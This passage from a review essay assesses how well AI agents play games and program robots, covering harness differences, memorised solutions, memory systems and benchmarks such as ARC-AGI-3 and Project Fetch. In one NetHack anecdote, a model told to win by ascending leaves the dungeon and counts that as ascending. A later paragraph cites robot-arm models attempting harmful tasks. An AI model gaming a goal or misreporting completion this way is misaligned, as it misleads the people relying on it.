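Other failures became rarer because the software prevented them. Without a location label, the models in *Research Notes* freely made up where they were. Even with the label, they sometimes argued that it must be wrong, until the developer told them that it came directly from the game's memory. By the time Opus 4.5 played, Hershey had also marked the arrow tiles as obstacles and made the harness wait for the character to stop moving before taking a screenshot. Zhang's text map helped the most, since it let Gemini 2.5 Pro avoid almost all the visual difficulties that slowed Claude down.

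Even the Opus 4.7 result doesn't isolate the model's improvement. Hershey had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, though the model could see the switches without zooming. He also let it press a button several times in one step during menus and dialogue, so battles took up less of its record. But he had earlier removed the critic and many of the hints. The model was also lucky to throw away an item that teaches Pokémon to dig their way out of caves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used that ability to leave the Mount Moon cave more than 100 times, going back to the start each time.

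### Comparing models when their harnesses differ

The step counts in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the games, tools and number of presses per step differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than 11 times as many steps in its first Blue run as GPT-5.1 used in Crystal, but only about 7.5 times as many hours, so GPT-5.1 evidently spent longer on each step. Zhang wrote on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that nobody should treat the Gemini and Claude streams as a serious competition.

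*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that Claude's stream is the best test of the underlying model because other harnesses help more. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do with little support, but people who use agents for real work also choose the tools, so a model's performance with a good harness matters to them. GPT-5 took almost two-thirds fewer steps than o3, but this is good evidence of a better model only if the developer kept the harness much the same.

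A few comparisons come closer to keeping the harness constant. In *Research Notes*, the three models performed similarly overall on a shared harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had got further than Claude in the public streams, but the developer was not convinced that it was meaningfully better under equal conditions, and its apparent lead may have come mostly from finding one tree.

Zhang later raced two models in the same game, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. By the time Gemini 3 Pro finished Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only four badges. Although this was a single race, it is strong evidence that the newer model was better at using that harness.

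Zhang also removed support step by step. By about March 2026, a newer Gemini model had finished Blue without the explored map, the walkability data or the two helpers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had relied on, using a harness comparable to Claude's. It could still write Python programs to plan its routes, which let it replace one of the helpers itself. This is better evidence of practical agency than a faster finish with the original tools would have been.

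At the opposite extreme, a harness can do so much that the model barely needs to understand the game. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, the fast selection model from Malde's Minecraft run, finished Red in under a week. Jev picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 guided it when it got stuck. The finish is therefore only weak evidence of what Jev could have done with the buttons alone.

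*SpeedrunBench* (2026) tested four recent models in one benchmark and counted the frames of game time they needed to win the first badge in Blue. At about 60 frames a second, the results come to:

| Player | Frames | Approximate game time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
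| Kimi K3 | Did not reach the badge | – |

A test that recorded only whether a model got the badge would have given the first three models the same score. The differences between them could still be partly luck, since each figure comes from one run. The benchmark also ends very early in the game, before most of the places where Claude got stuck.

### Screenshots alone and a remembered plot

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said the model had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received screenshots but no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Fable 5 no longer needed the support that had helped earlier models finish. However, Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts.

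Hu therefore built a small public harness that gave Fable 5 only a screenshot and its own notes on each turn. Playing a Chinese translation of FireRed, the model won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It had learned that the character can jump down ledges but not climb them, written this in its notes and stopped trying to climb. The run ended after 2,000 turns, so it supports Anthropic's claim only for the opening part of the game. Hu estimates that a full run would take tens of thousands of turns and cost at least a thousand dollars, assuming the model didn't slow down in the difficult caves.

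The model also knew things about the game before playing it. In the logs, its notes from turn 78 say that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, but the game did not mention this item until turn 219. Hu had told the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but this could not remove what it had learned in training. Guides to the original region have been online for decades, and Claude and Gemini both regularly referred to things they could only have learned from them.

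This knowledge weakens Pokémon as a test of planning, because a model that remembers the order of the towns and badges doesn't have to work out what to do next. It helps less with individual rooms and puzzles, and it can evidently mislead a model that doesn't check it against the screen. The models in *Research Notes* all recalled that Professor Oak first appears in the grass outside town, but they often mistook his assistant for him and spent hundreds of actions in the laboratory trying to continue the story. According to Google, telling Gemini to play as a complete newcomer plausibly reduced its false statements.

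Hu also tried Fable 5 with the same harness on a Chinese version of Crystal. Over 763 turns and several restarts, the model never got past the first route, although it worked out how the ledges behaved. Hu concludes that the model's fluency in FireRed came from more detailed memories of that game. The result fits this explanation, but it comes from one short session, and one confusing route could have stopped the model for other reasons. Crystal also has plenty of guides, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro finished it with harnesses that supplied more information.

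Hu next plans to test the model on a map it cannot have memorised, such as a version of the game with altered geography. A model that relied on memory to reach the next city would go the wrong way and would have to notice the mistake from the screen.

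## Repeated trials and unfamiliar games

Most reported completions are single runs of famous games, so the success rates are uncertain and the models may have remembered solutions from training. Researchers can deal with the first problem by repeating a task in several worlds, and with the second by using games that no model has seen.

### Half an hour to reach the dragon

*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Harvard, MIT and other universities, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could kill the Ender Dragon in three worlds. The task comes from MCU, a suite of automatically scored Minecraft tasks. The agents saw the screen and also received their position, health and inventory as text. They could press keys or call a few basic procedures, such as walking to given coordinates, but had no ready-made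 routines for cutting down trees, mining or building portals.

Each run lasted 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes of game time. Some runs took up to 14 hours of real time, so the game evidently paused while the model generated its actions. Death was a bigger setback than in ordinary Minecraft, because the agent lost everything it had built as well as everything it was carrying. It started again with only its stored memory.

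None of the 48 dragon runs, which include tests of reduced versions of the memory system, killed the dragon. They all ran out of steps. The table gives the average number of milestones out of 24 for the main comparison:

| What the agent could keep | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG: a searchable text log | 8.3 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
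| VISTA: saved images and notes | 9.0 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Multimodal filesystem memory | 10.7 | 10.3 | 16.0 |

Without memory, the three models did about equally badly, and extra steps didn't help the two stronger ones. Astra completed 6.3 milestones in 12,000 steps in a shorter test that ends with a diamond, and also 6.3 in the dragon task, where it had three times as many steps. The two milestone lists begin with the same items, so the agent probably got stuck rather than running out of steps.

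With the filesystem memory, Astra completed 16 milestones in each of the three worlds. The sixteenth is picking up netherrack, the basic stone of the Nether, and the next is killing a blaze. In the Gemini run, the team took 102 minutes to reach the Nether portal, and nearly all of the work came after that. Half an hour is therefore too short to show whether Astra could finish the game if it had a day.

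### How the memory helped

After each stretch of play, the harness saves the images, the game data and the actions, then adds a line to an index. A shortened entry might look like this:

```json
{"steps": [2444, 2703], "action": "walk to x=3153, z=1401",
 "outcome": "moved 0.2 blocks", "tags": ["stuck"], "record": "episode 48"}
```

The agent can search these lines by place, time or outcome and then open the original images. It also keeps its own files of facts, plans and reusable procedures, with references to the episodes that support them. It can therefore check its notes against the images, which addresses the false notes that held back the Pokémon agents. One agent noted a sheep on a hillside and planned to return for food. Before going back, it enlarged the saved image, found that the animal was a wolf and corrected the note. It could not have checked the note with only a written summary.

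The agents also repaired their tools. After dying in lava, one agent traced the death to a procedure that released the sneak key, which keeps a player from walking off an edge. It stopped using that procedure. For its next lava crossing, it used another procedure, written in the previous life, that places one block at a time while sneaking. It called this procedure nine times without losing health and reached the pool where it mined obsidian.

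Two further tests measured what carries over to a new task. In the first, new agents had to find iron, diamond or gold in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 1 of 12 trials with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents whose inherited memory ended before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than agents with none, so the benefit came from knowing where the ore was, not from searching better. In the second test, saved procedures had a smaller but more general effect, cutting the steps needed for three new tasks by 7% to 30%, averaged over five seeds each.

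The memory also made runs cheaper. In one dragon run each with Claude Opus 5, the agent with the filesystem cost $108 and the agent without memory cost $969, largely because it called the model almost twice as often and processed more than three times as many tokens.

It is less clear which part of the system accounts for its results. Without the saved images, the index or the regular revision of notes, Astra's average in the dragon task fell to between 9.0 and 9.7, below the averages of two simpler systems, PRO-LONG and VISTA. Removing a part may have left the agent with instructions and habits that no longer fitted its tools. The paper also gives three runs for every average, which would require 48 runs for four reduced versions, two models and two tasks, but it counts only 24 for these tests.

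### Two conflicting results on learning from experience

An agent that improves after a failure should also do better the next time it faces a similar task. *MineEvolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 tasks from the MCU suite, ranging from wooden tools to diamond equipment. A language model made the plans, and STEVE-1, a policy that sees the screen and follows short written instructions, carried out the movements.

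After each subgoal, MineEvolve records what changed in the inventory, what kind of failure occurred and whether the player made progress. It turns successes into "skills" and repeated failures into "remedies". For example, if the player keeps moving near a block without obtaining it, the remedy may be to clear whatever is in the way or take another route. When the same pattern appears later, the planner keeps the completed part of its plan and rewrites the rest.

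With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the success rates were:

| Tasks | STEVE-1 alone | With DEPS, a planner that stores no lasting knowledge | With MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 25.6% | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| Stone | 18.7% | 72.4% | 94.8% |
| Iron | 2.5% | 20.3% | 60.1% |
| Diamond | 0% | 3.7% | 18.9% |
| All 70 | 7.3% | 31.7% | 54.9% |

DEPS and MineEvolve differ in more than memory, so the clearest evidence of memory's effect comes from a separate test. Xie and colleagues let the system gather knowledge for up to 400 episodes, froze it, and then tested the system on the four hardest groups of tasks. The average success rate rose from 25.1% with no stored experience to about 35%, and nearly half of that gain came from the first 50 episodes. Free-form written reflections, which many agents keep, raised the rate only to 29.6%.

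Several of the same researchers then reached a much less favourable result with stricter controls. In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can do better the second time because it still has a tool, the world has changed in its favour or it was lucky. They therefore reset the world and the inventory so that only the stored experience carried over. They also compared agents with no experience, experience of a related task, experience of an unrelated task, and experience of the related tasks in a shuffled order.

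In the test with stone tools, agents with related experience passed 5% of the stages on average, compared with 15% for agents without experience. If experience helps because of what it contains, the agents with related experience should have done better. Related experience also lowered the scores for wooden tools. It helped slightly with crafting from a different kind of wood, but its advantage over the other two kinds of experience came from one of the five seeds, and without that seed it did worse than they did.

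This is weak evidence that stored experience is useless, because the agents were failing for more basic reasons. Each stage had a limit of 450 steps, or less than 23 seconds of game time. The agents also couldn't reliably chop a tree, so they had little opportunity to use what they had learned about stone pickaxes. In a separate audit, the three best configurations each attempted 42 runs that began with collecting wood, and no more than two of those runs reached a crafting table.

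The two studies' results on planning also differ. JARVIS-1, an agent that combines a language model with STEVE-1, succeeded in 41% to 44% of the *MineEvolve* tasks, several times the rate of STEVE-1 alone. In *MC-EvoBench*, JARVIS-1 passed at most 2.8% of stages with a language model planning and 7.5% without one. The tasks and scores differ, but that alone should not turn a planner from a large help into a handicap. How each team connected the planner to the controls probably matters a great deal, and a percentage from either benchmark measures the whole system, including that connection.

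### NetHack and the meaning of a win

NetHack creates a new dungeon for every game and normally ends the game for good when the character dies. So a player can't memorise the route, or wear down an obstacle by respawning as the Gemini agents did with the dragon. To win, which players call ascending, the player must fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon, carry it out and offer it to a god.

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines NetHack with five simpler groups of games. Each model plays each task between 5 and 25 times with different random seeds, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page. The NetHack score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the character reaches. Cupiał and colleagues explain that the value of each level comes from recordings of human games. It equals the share of players reaching that level who went on to win, so a new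 character scores 0% and a winner scores 100%.

Early levels count for little on this scale because most people who reach them still die. When BALROG appeared, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5%. GPT-5 later used ready-made skills to reach the fourth dungeon level in most games, which is still very early in the game.

In informal runs from 2026, a user of asciinema, a site for sharing recordings of terminal sessions, told GPT-5.6 Luna to win NetHack in normal mode. The model left the dungeon almost at once, which ends the game with the message that the character escaped. The user then specified that it had to win by ascending, but the model walked out again and treated this as ascending. In a third session, it gave up on the first level. These runs used a low reasoning setting, so they can't show how well the model plays at its best.

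GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem in Hack, NetHack's predecessor. AI Digest, which runs a public experiment with groups of AI agents, reports that the model spent four days following the walls of the first level looking for the stairs down and never found them. The agent persisted, but it needed to suspect that its search method was wrong.

### Factories and repeated campaigns

In Factorio, players build automated factories, and they can always build a larger factory or make a more complicated product. The *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), by Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan, has language models play by writing Python programs and receive the game's responses as text. The agent has fixed production targets in one half of the test, while in the other it starts on a new map and has to build the largest factory it can.

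The models of early 2025 could place machines and connect short production lines, and in the open half some discovered that electric drills would speed up their growth. But the models failed at products such as electronic circuits, which need separate supply lines of iron and copper to meet. Hopkins and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning and weak analysis of errors. Such a factory is a good test of dependent steps because a misplaced belt can block everything the agent adds afterwards. These results are too old to show what current models can do.

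Epoch AI also tests whether a model gets better at a game by playing it repeatedly. Its agents play the first five days of a campaign ten times in a row in Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game about exploring a wilderness. Each agent's own notes are its only lasting memory.

The agents learned little from their own notes. Epoch AI then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed information about the game and all the advice an experienced player could think of. This raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, depending on the model, and left all three well below an expert's 20. The models evidently had trouble applying good advice at the right moment. The Gemini agents' long delay in attacking the dragon's crystals suggests a similar problem, though the consequences in Minecraft were much milder.

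### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent no advice, not even an explanation of the rules, the controls or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the games specifically for this benchmark and released the full version in March 2026. Each game has several levels and takes place on a small grid of coloured cells. The agent might find that one action moves a block, that touching a certain shape changes the block's colour, and that the level ends when the colour matches a marker. Later levels combine such rules or add new ones. People with no training can solve every game. The foundation keeps the games it uses for verified scores private.

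The score measures how efficiently an agent finds the solution. ARC Prize counted how many actions people needed for each level. At launch, it scored a completed level by the square of the ratio between the two counts:

score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

If people need 20 actions and an agent needs 60, the agent scores (20 ÷ 60)², or about 11%. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as people scores 1%. An agent that finishes by trying everything until something works therefore scores almost nothing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a score for completion alone would hide how much experience an agent needed. Most of the Minecraft and Pokémon runs have this problem, because an agent loses no points for 605 deaths or for days spent circling a gym.

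The scores rose extremely quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from its reports on the two newer models. Six months after launch, language models could learn an unfamiliar game, though at launch it was reasonable to conclude that they couldn't.

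The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so ARC Prize uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which determine what stays in the record as a game goes on. An agent in an unfamiliar game depends heavily on that record because it can't rely on a guide it learned in training. If it loses the note that a certain shape is deadly, it has to use more actions to rediscover this.

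This help is more general than the text map that carried Gemini 2.5 Pro through Pokémon. A map built from a game's memory works only in that game, but a better way of keeping records could also help in an office or workshop. The 62.7% is the fairer number for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own software around it.

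ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the text-log harness from the Minecraft comparison, with a sandbox where the model could run its own code. In such a sandbox, an agent can write a small simulation of the rules it has worked out and test a plan there before taking any counted actions. On the levels Astra completed, it generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

These scores are limited evidence of practical agency for two reasons. First, the games used for verified scores were hidden, but ARC Prize had released a preview with playable games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's results. A developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar puzzles, and ARC Prize's results can't be used to distinguish that kind of preparation from a general ability to learn. Second, the games are short. A mistake wastes actions, but the player can restart the level, so it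 won't be missing something hours later because it used it up or broke it. Astra's results are consistent with this difference between short and long games. The model came close to a perfect score in ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness, but in Minecraft it stopped at the entrance to the Nether, even with a good memory system.

### Blocks that will not balance

BuilderBench sets unfamiliar problems in a world with familiar physics. An agent must use a simulated robot arm to arrange cubes into a target structure. It receives the cubes' positions as text and can call commands such as one that picks up a cube and places it at given coordinates, so it doesn't need to control each joint. The benchmark has more than 50 tasks. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, reports that three of the strongest models available in March 2026, GPT-5.2,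 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all failed the hard tasks.

In one of these, two cubes have to rest side by side on top of a third, forming a T. Every cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 centimetres from the middle of the lower one, exactly above its edge. The slightest nudge from the gripper tips it off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees, so that its corners point towards the upper cubes. The distance from the middle of a square to its corner is

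(4 ÷ 2) × √2 ≈ 2.8 centimetres,

which leaves about 0.8 centimetres of support beyond each upper cube's centre.

Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and could write a summary for itself after each one. It correctly noted that a cube with half its base unsupported was unstable. It then guessed that the two upper cubes would hold each other up and planned to place them more precisely, but it never tried turning the lower cube.

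Another task requires two cubes to float in mid-air, one above the other. The arm can do this by stacking the cubes, gripping them together and holding them up. Claude Opus 4.6 instead assumed there was an invisible base under the target, even though the cubes had ended up on the ground there in its first attempt. After dropping that idea, it used one cube to support the other, knowing that this could put only one of them in place.

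In a third task, the model attributed its errors to an inaccurate grip but didn't test this explanation. Ghugare and colleagues see a common pattern in which the model nearly always chose the action it expected to solve the task at once, and almost never one that would give it new information. A person with the same cubes would probably play with them for a while.

Three attempts are not many for learning by experiment, and text coordinates may make some solutions harder to imagine. But the models solved easier tasks with as many as nine cubes, so they could follow the format and had some grasp of how blocks behave. The age of the test is a bigger limitation. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. Newer models do much better on that benchmark, and may well do better on BuilderBench too.

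A small private test gives some reason to think so. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a game with ten rooms and three keys that a blogger wrote in April 2026. In its hardest puzzle, the player must find a crank's missing handle elsewhere in the game, then turn the crank to rotate the room next to it. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to finish the game. Claude Fable 5 had worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but had not escaped.

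According to derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, the harness in this test required the agent to consider before every action which move would tell it most about its current hypotheses. The BuilderBench agent rarely did this by itself. After acting, the agent in this test could revise, discard or confirm its hypotheses. The blogger had also adjusted the harness the night before the success, so the result can't be credited to the new model alone.

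A popular game can sometimes serve the same purpose as a new one. Before rerunning a test based on Baba Is You, in which players change the rules by pushing words around, Quesma (2026) checked whether the models could recall the solutions and found no sign that they could. Nobody reported a comparable check for Portal.

### Whether game scores track other abilities

In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), Lanxiang Hu, Mingjia Huo and colleagues tested 13 models on well-known games, including Super Mario Bros., Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They added software that described the screen and kept a simple memory, so that misread screens would not decide the results. They also standardised the instructions and took steps to keep models from relying on memorised answers.

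Comparing the game scores with results on other tests showed that each game matched a different mixture of abilities, so a high score in one game did not reveal a general talent for games. For an employer, a good result in Sokoban, where one careless push can make a level impossible, is evidence of different abilities from a good result in a game of quick reactions.

Newer and larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so two scores can be correlated even if they measure unrelated skills. With only 13 models, one or two outliers can also change the correlation substantially.

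Hu, Huo and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single game and found that it improved at other games and at planning tasks outside games. This is better evidence of a shared skill than a correlation, because the improvement followed a change the researchers made to the model. But the planning tasks were small and tidy, and the model didn't have to pursue a goal over hours of work.

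The Minecraft memory study also tested the same models and memory systems in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits, on 25 tasks scored from 0 to 1. Astra averaged 0.267 without lasting memory, 0.375 with PRO-LONG, 0.400 with VISTA and 0.440 with the filesystem. The four setups ranked in the same order as in the dragon task, but the gain from the filesystem was smaller. It multiplied Astra's KiCad score by about 1.6, compared with about 2.5 for its Minecraft milestones.

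One KiCad task was to change a circuit's supply from 9 volts to 5. The program returned "OK" after the edit in both the VISTA run and the filesystem run. The VISTA agent accepted the "OK", and its finished drawing still specified 9 volts. The filesystem agent inspected the resulting circuit file and delivered a drawing that specified 5 volts.

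## A language model programs a robot dog

An agent that programs a robot has to rely on sensors to find out what the robot did, whereas an agent using KiCad can check its work by opening a file. Anthropic's Project Fetch tested Claude on programming a robot dog. Claude wrote programs and read the results, much as the Gemini agents did in Minecraft. In the first phase, in August 2025, Claude helped a team of people. In the second, published in June 2026, a newer Claude model worked without a team.

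The robot in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) was an off-the-shelf Unitree Go2, and nobody in either phase had to teach it to walk. Robots of this type commonly have a low-level controller that accepts a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, then moves the legs and keeps the robot upright. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a similar division of work for a drone. An AI model generated the control station, while existing firmware kept the drone level. The paper suggests that AI may not yet be ready to write such firmware.

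### Eight beginners and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first phase. The company recruited eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with much experience with robots, and randomly split them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. Each team had a day to make its robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass.

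The teams began with the manufacturer's controller, mainly to get to know the robot. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program for steering it. For the last stage, they needed programs that tracked the robot's position, detected the ball and made the robot fetch it without anyone steering.

| Task | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
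|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Connect to the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connect to the lidar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a steering program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch the ball with that program | Yes | Yes | Not timed, but the program worked |
| Track the robot's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detect the ball | No | Yes | Yes |
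| Fetch the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed an incorrect claim and gave up on the easiest method. It still had no connection at lunchtime, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint, without which its total time would probably have been longer.

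After it connected to the camera, the team without Claude wrote its steering program and tracked the robot's position faster than the team with Claude. However, its program showed the driver only occasional still images, while the other team's program streamed video.

The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the team without it. It tried several approaches at once and also worked on side projects, such as a program for controlling the robot with ordinary sentences. One of its position-tracking programs was almost right, but the coordinates were flipped. The team switched to a different approach, failed with it and only then fixed the original program. Claude made new code so quick to write that starting again may have seemed easier than looking for the fault.

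### Claude Opus 4.7 without a team

Before the first phase, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in the second phase Claude Opus 4.7 connected to the robot and completed every task that either human team had completed, except those that required a person to drive.

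A researcher plugged a laptop running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the robot and entered the first prompt. After that, the researcher only approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. The researcher gave very little help, but the approvals make the trials weaker evidence that the model would have noticed an unfinished task by itself.

To connect to a sensor, Opus 4.7 had to find the right software and settings, request data and decode it. The human teams had struggled to choose among the possible methods, but the model quickly found the best one, and much of its code worked on the first try. Ilie and colleagues say little about how the model tested its programs, but most of these tasks have an obvious check. A camera program returns either a picture or an error, and the robot's recorded position should change when it walks.

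| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that all three completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for those four plus detecting the ball | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the other team. These ratios may be somewhat too high, because team members sometimes worked on different tasks at once, as when one person kept working on the lidar while the rest of the team moved on. If the teams' totals add up the time for each task, they count this overlapping time twice.

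Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, but only 8% less than the team without Claude, so the large gap mostly reflects how much the team with Claude wrote. Opus 4.7 did get more done than the team without Claude, which had no working ball detector.

The trials provide only a little evidence of recovery, partly because so much of the code worked immediately. In the one example that Ilie and colleagues describe, the model chose an outdated method for detecting the ball but worked around its weaknesses. This choice probably explains why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others. The job was also short compared with the games. An early failure could block later tasks, since detecting the ball requires a camera image, but the model never had to manage the consequences of a mistake for hours.

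### Pushing the ball home

Opus 4.7 also tried to program the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The robot got behind the ball and into position to knock it towards the fake grass, but it controlled its pushes poorly and did not bring the ball back. The team using Claude had got about as far the year before.

An accident on the first day illustrates what a program without feedback can do. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without realising that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. A program for that instruction could be as simple as this:

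```python
robot.move(forward=1.0)    # metres per second
time.sleep(5)
robot.stop()
```

The robot's sensors have no effect on this program. A program with feedback measures the result of its actions and uses it to choose the next one:

```python
while lidar.distance_ahead() > 1.0:    # metres
    robot.move(forward=0.5)
robot.stop()
```

This second program needs only one measurement, and the table doesn't move. A program that pushes a ball has to track where the ball is, which way it is rolling and how the last push changed its course. It then has to adjust the next push before this information is out of date.

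Small errors matter because of the ball's shape. Suppose a narrow part of the robot touches the ball slightly to the left of its centre. If r is the ball's radius, d is the sideways distance from its centre and friction is negligible, the ball moves off to the right at an angle θ, where

sin θ = d / r.

With a radius of 20 centimetres and an error of 2 centimetres, sin θ is 0.1 and the angle is about 5.7 degrees. After three metres, the ball is

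3 × tan 5.7° ≈ 0.3 metres

off course. If the robot keeps walking straight ahead, it next touches the ball even further from the centre and sends it further to the right. The robot therefore has to keep moving around the ball to correct its direction. It can't stop to think, because the ball may roll on without it.

As in the Minecraft fights, the model is too slow to make these corrections one at a time, so it has to write a program that makes them, watch the results and improve the program. People using a controller could nudge the ball home after some practice, although neither human team managed to write a program that did.

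Mistakes in the other tasks are easier to correct. When a connection fails, the robot and the laptop stay as they are while the model reads the error and tries again. The model can also run a ball detector on the same saved picture repeatedly. Even so, the team with Claude trained a green-ball detector that worked well in tests but at first failed when the ball was on the green fake grass.

Walking to the ball requires feedback, but the robot can stop and measure its position again, and a ball at rest will still be there. The walk was easier in an open warehouse than it would be in most buildings. Berman and colleagues later had several models steer the same type of robot around a loop of office corridors using its camera images, and all of them failed. In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small trash can was safely to the left when it was directly ahead. The robot caught a leg in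 it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

Their simulated tests suggest that using feedback takes several skills. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on noticing that a turn was incomplete and correcting it. In another test, invisible walls blocked the direct route to a goal, and the model had to infer from its lack of progress that it needed a different one. There, Opus 4.7 scored 3% and Opus 4.6 scored 15%.

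### Whether a newer model could fetch the ball

A researcher at Anthropic with more robotics experience than the volunteers did write a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot and its sensors were good enough, and the model lacked a suitable program. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could write one with more time and a fuller harness. That is reasonable, but they didn't report testing it. If the harness included a ready-made function for controlling the ball, a person would have solved the hardest part.

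Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* gives some support to this optimism. Models had to write code that made a drone find a person in an office and follow them. The project split this into five tasks and compared the models with reference programs that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had written with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat the reference programs on average in three of the five tasks. On a real drone, its code also followed a person more closely than the reference program did.

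Following a person takes constant feedback, because the drone must keep them in view and at a steady distance. But the drone doesn't have to touch the person, so a slight error in its position doesn't send them off in another direction. Fable 5 could also practise in simulation, and in one run it built a simple simulation to find bugs before submitting its code. Every test in Project Fetch used the physical robot, so a simulated ball might be one of the most useful additions, if it rolled like the real one. A bad model of the surroundings can also mislead an agent. Fable 5 made an inaccurate map of the office and flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

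Newer models can also handle some objects directly. Robocurve, a company that tests robot AI, gave two models camera images and let them position a pair of robot arms for tasks such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of the 80 trials it attempted, and GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 97. Unlike a rolling ball, an object in a gripper usually stays in place while the model generates a response, so these results don't show whether either model could control a rolling ball.

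### Beginners as a yardstick

The first phase compared only two teams on one day, so one unlucky decision, such as giving up on the right way to connect to the robot, could explain much of the difference between them. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, and members of the team without it found it strange to work that way. Some felt their coding had become less sharp. Anthropic expects a smaller gap between teams of people less used to AI.

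The second phase compared Opus 4.7 with people on their first day with the robot, who would presumably have been faster on a second day. The model may also have had a head start, since a lot of information about connecting to this robot was online and some of it could have been in its training data. Anthropic presents the first experiment as a step towards models that can operate previously unknown hardware, but a commercial robot with plenty of online documentation is only a partial test of that. The experienced researcher's time would be a better comparison for speed, but Ilie and colleagues don't report it.

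Anthropic also developed the model, chose the tasks and judged whether the model had succeeded. It picked fetching partly because beginners could make progress on it within a day, so the tasks are not a representative sample of what robotics engineers do. Besides Opus 4.7, the team tried another newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in preliminary trials. Ilie and colleagues left those trials out because the set-up and the way the model ran would have made the comparison unfair.

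They call Claude "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, since its times varied little between the three trials. But even if it succeeded in all three, the same kind of 95% interval as for the Gemini run would include success rates as low as about 29%. The drone results give a practical reason for caution about small numbers of trials, since Anthropic and Andon Labs found that models' average runs were about six months behind their best ones.

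## Language models and the control of rovers, household robots and excavators

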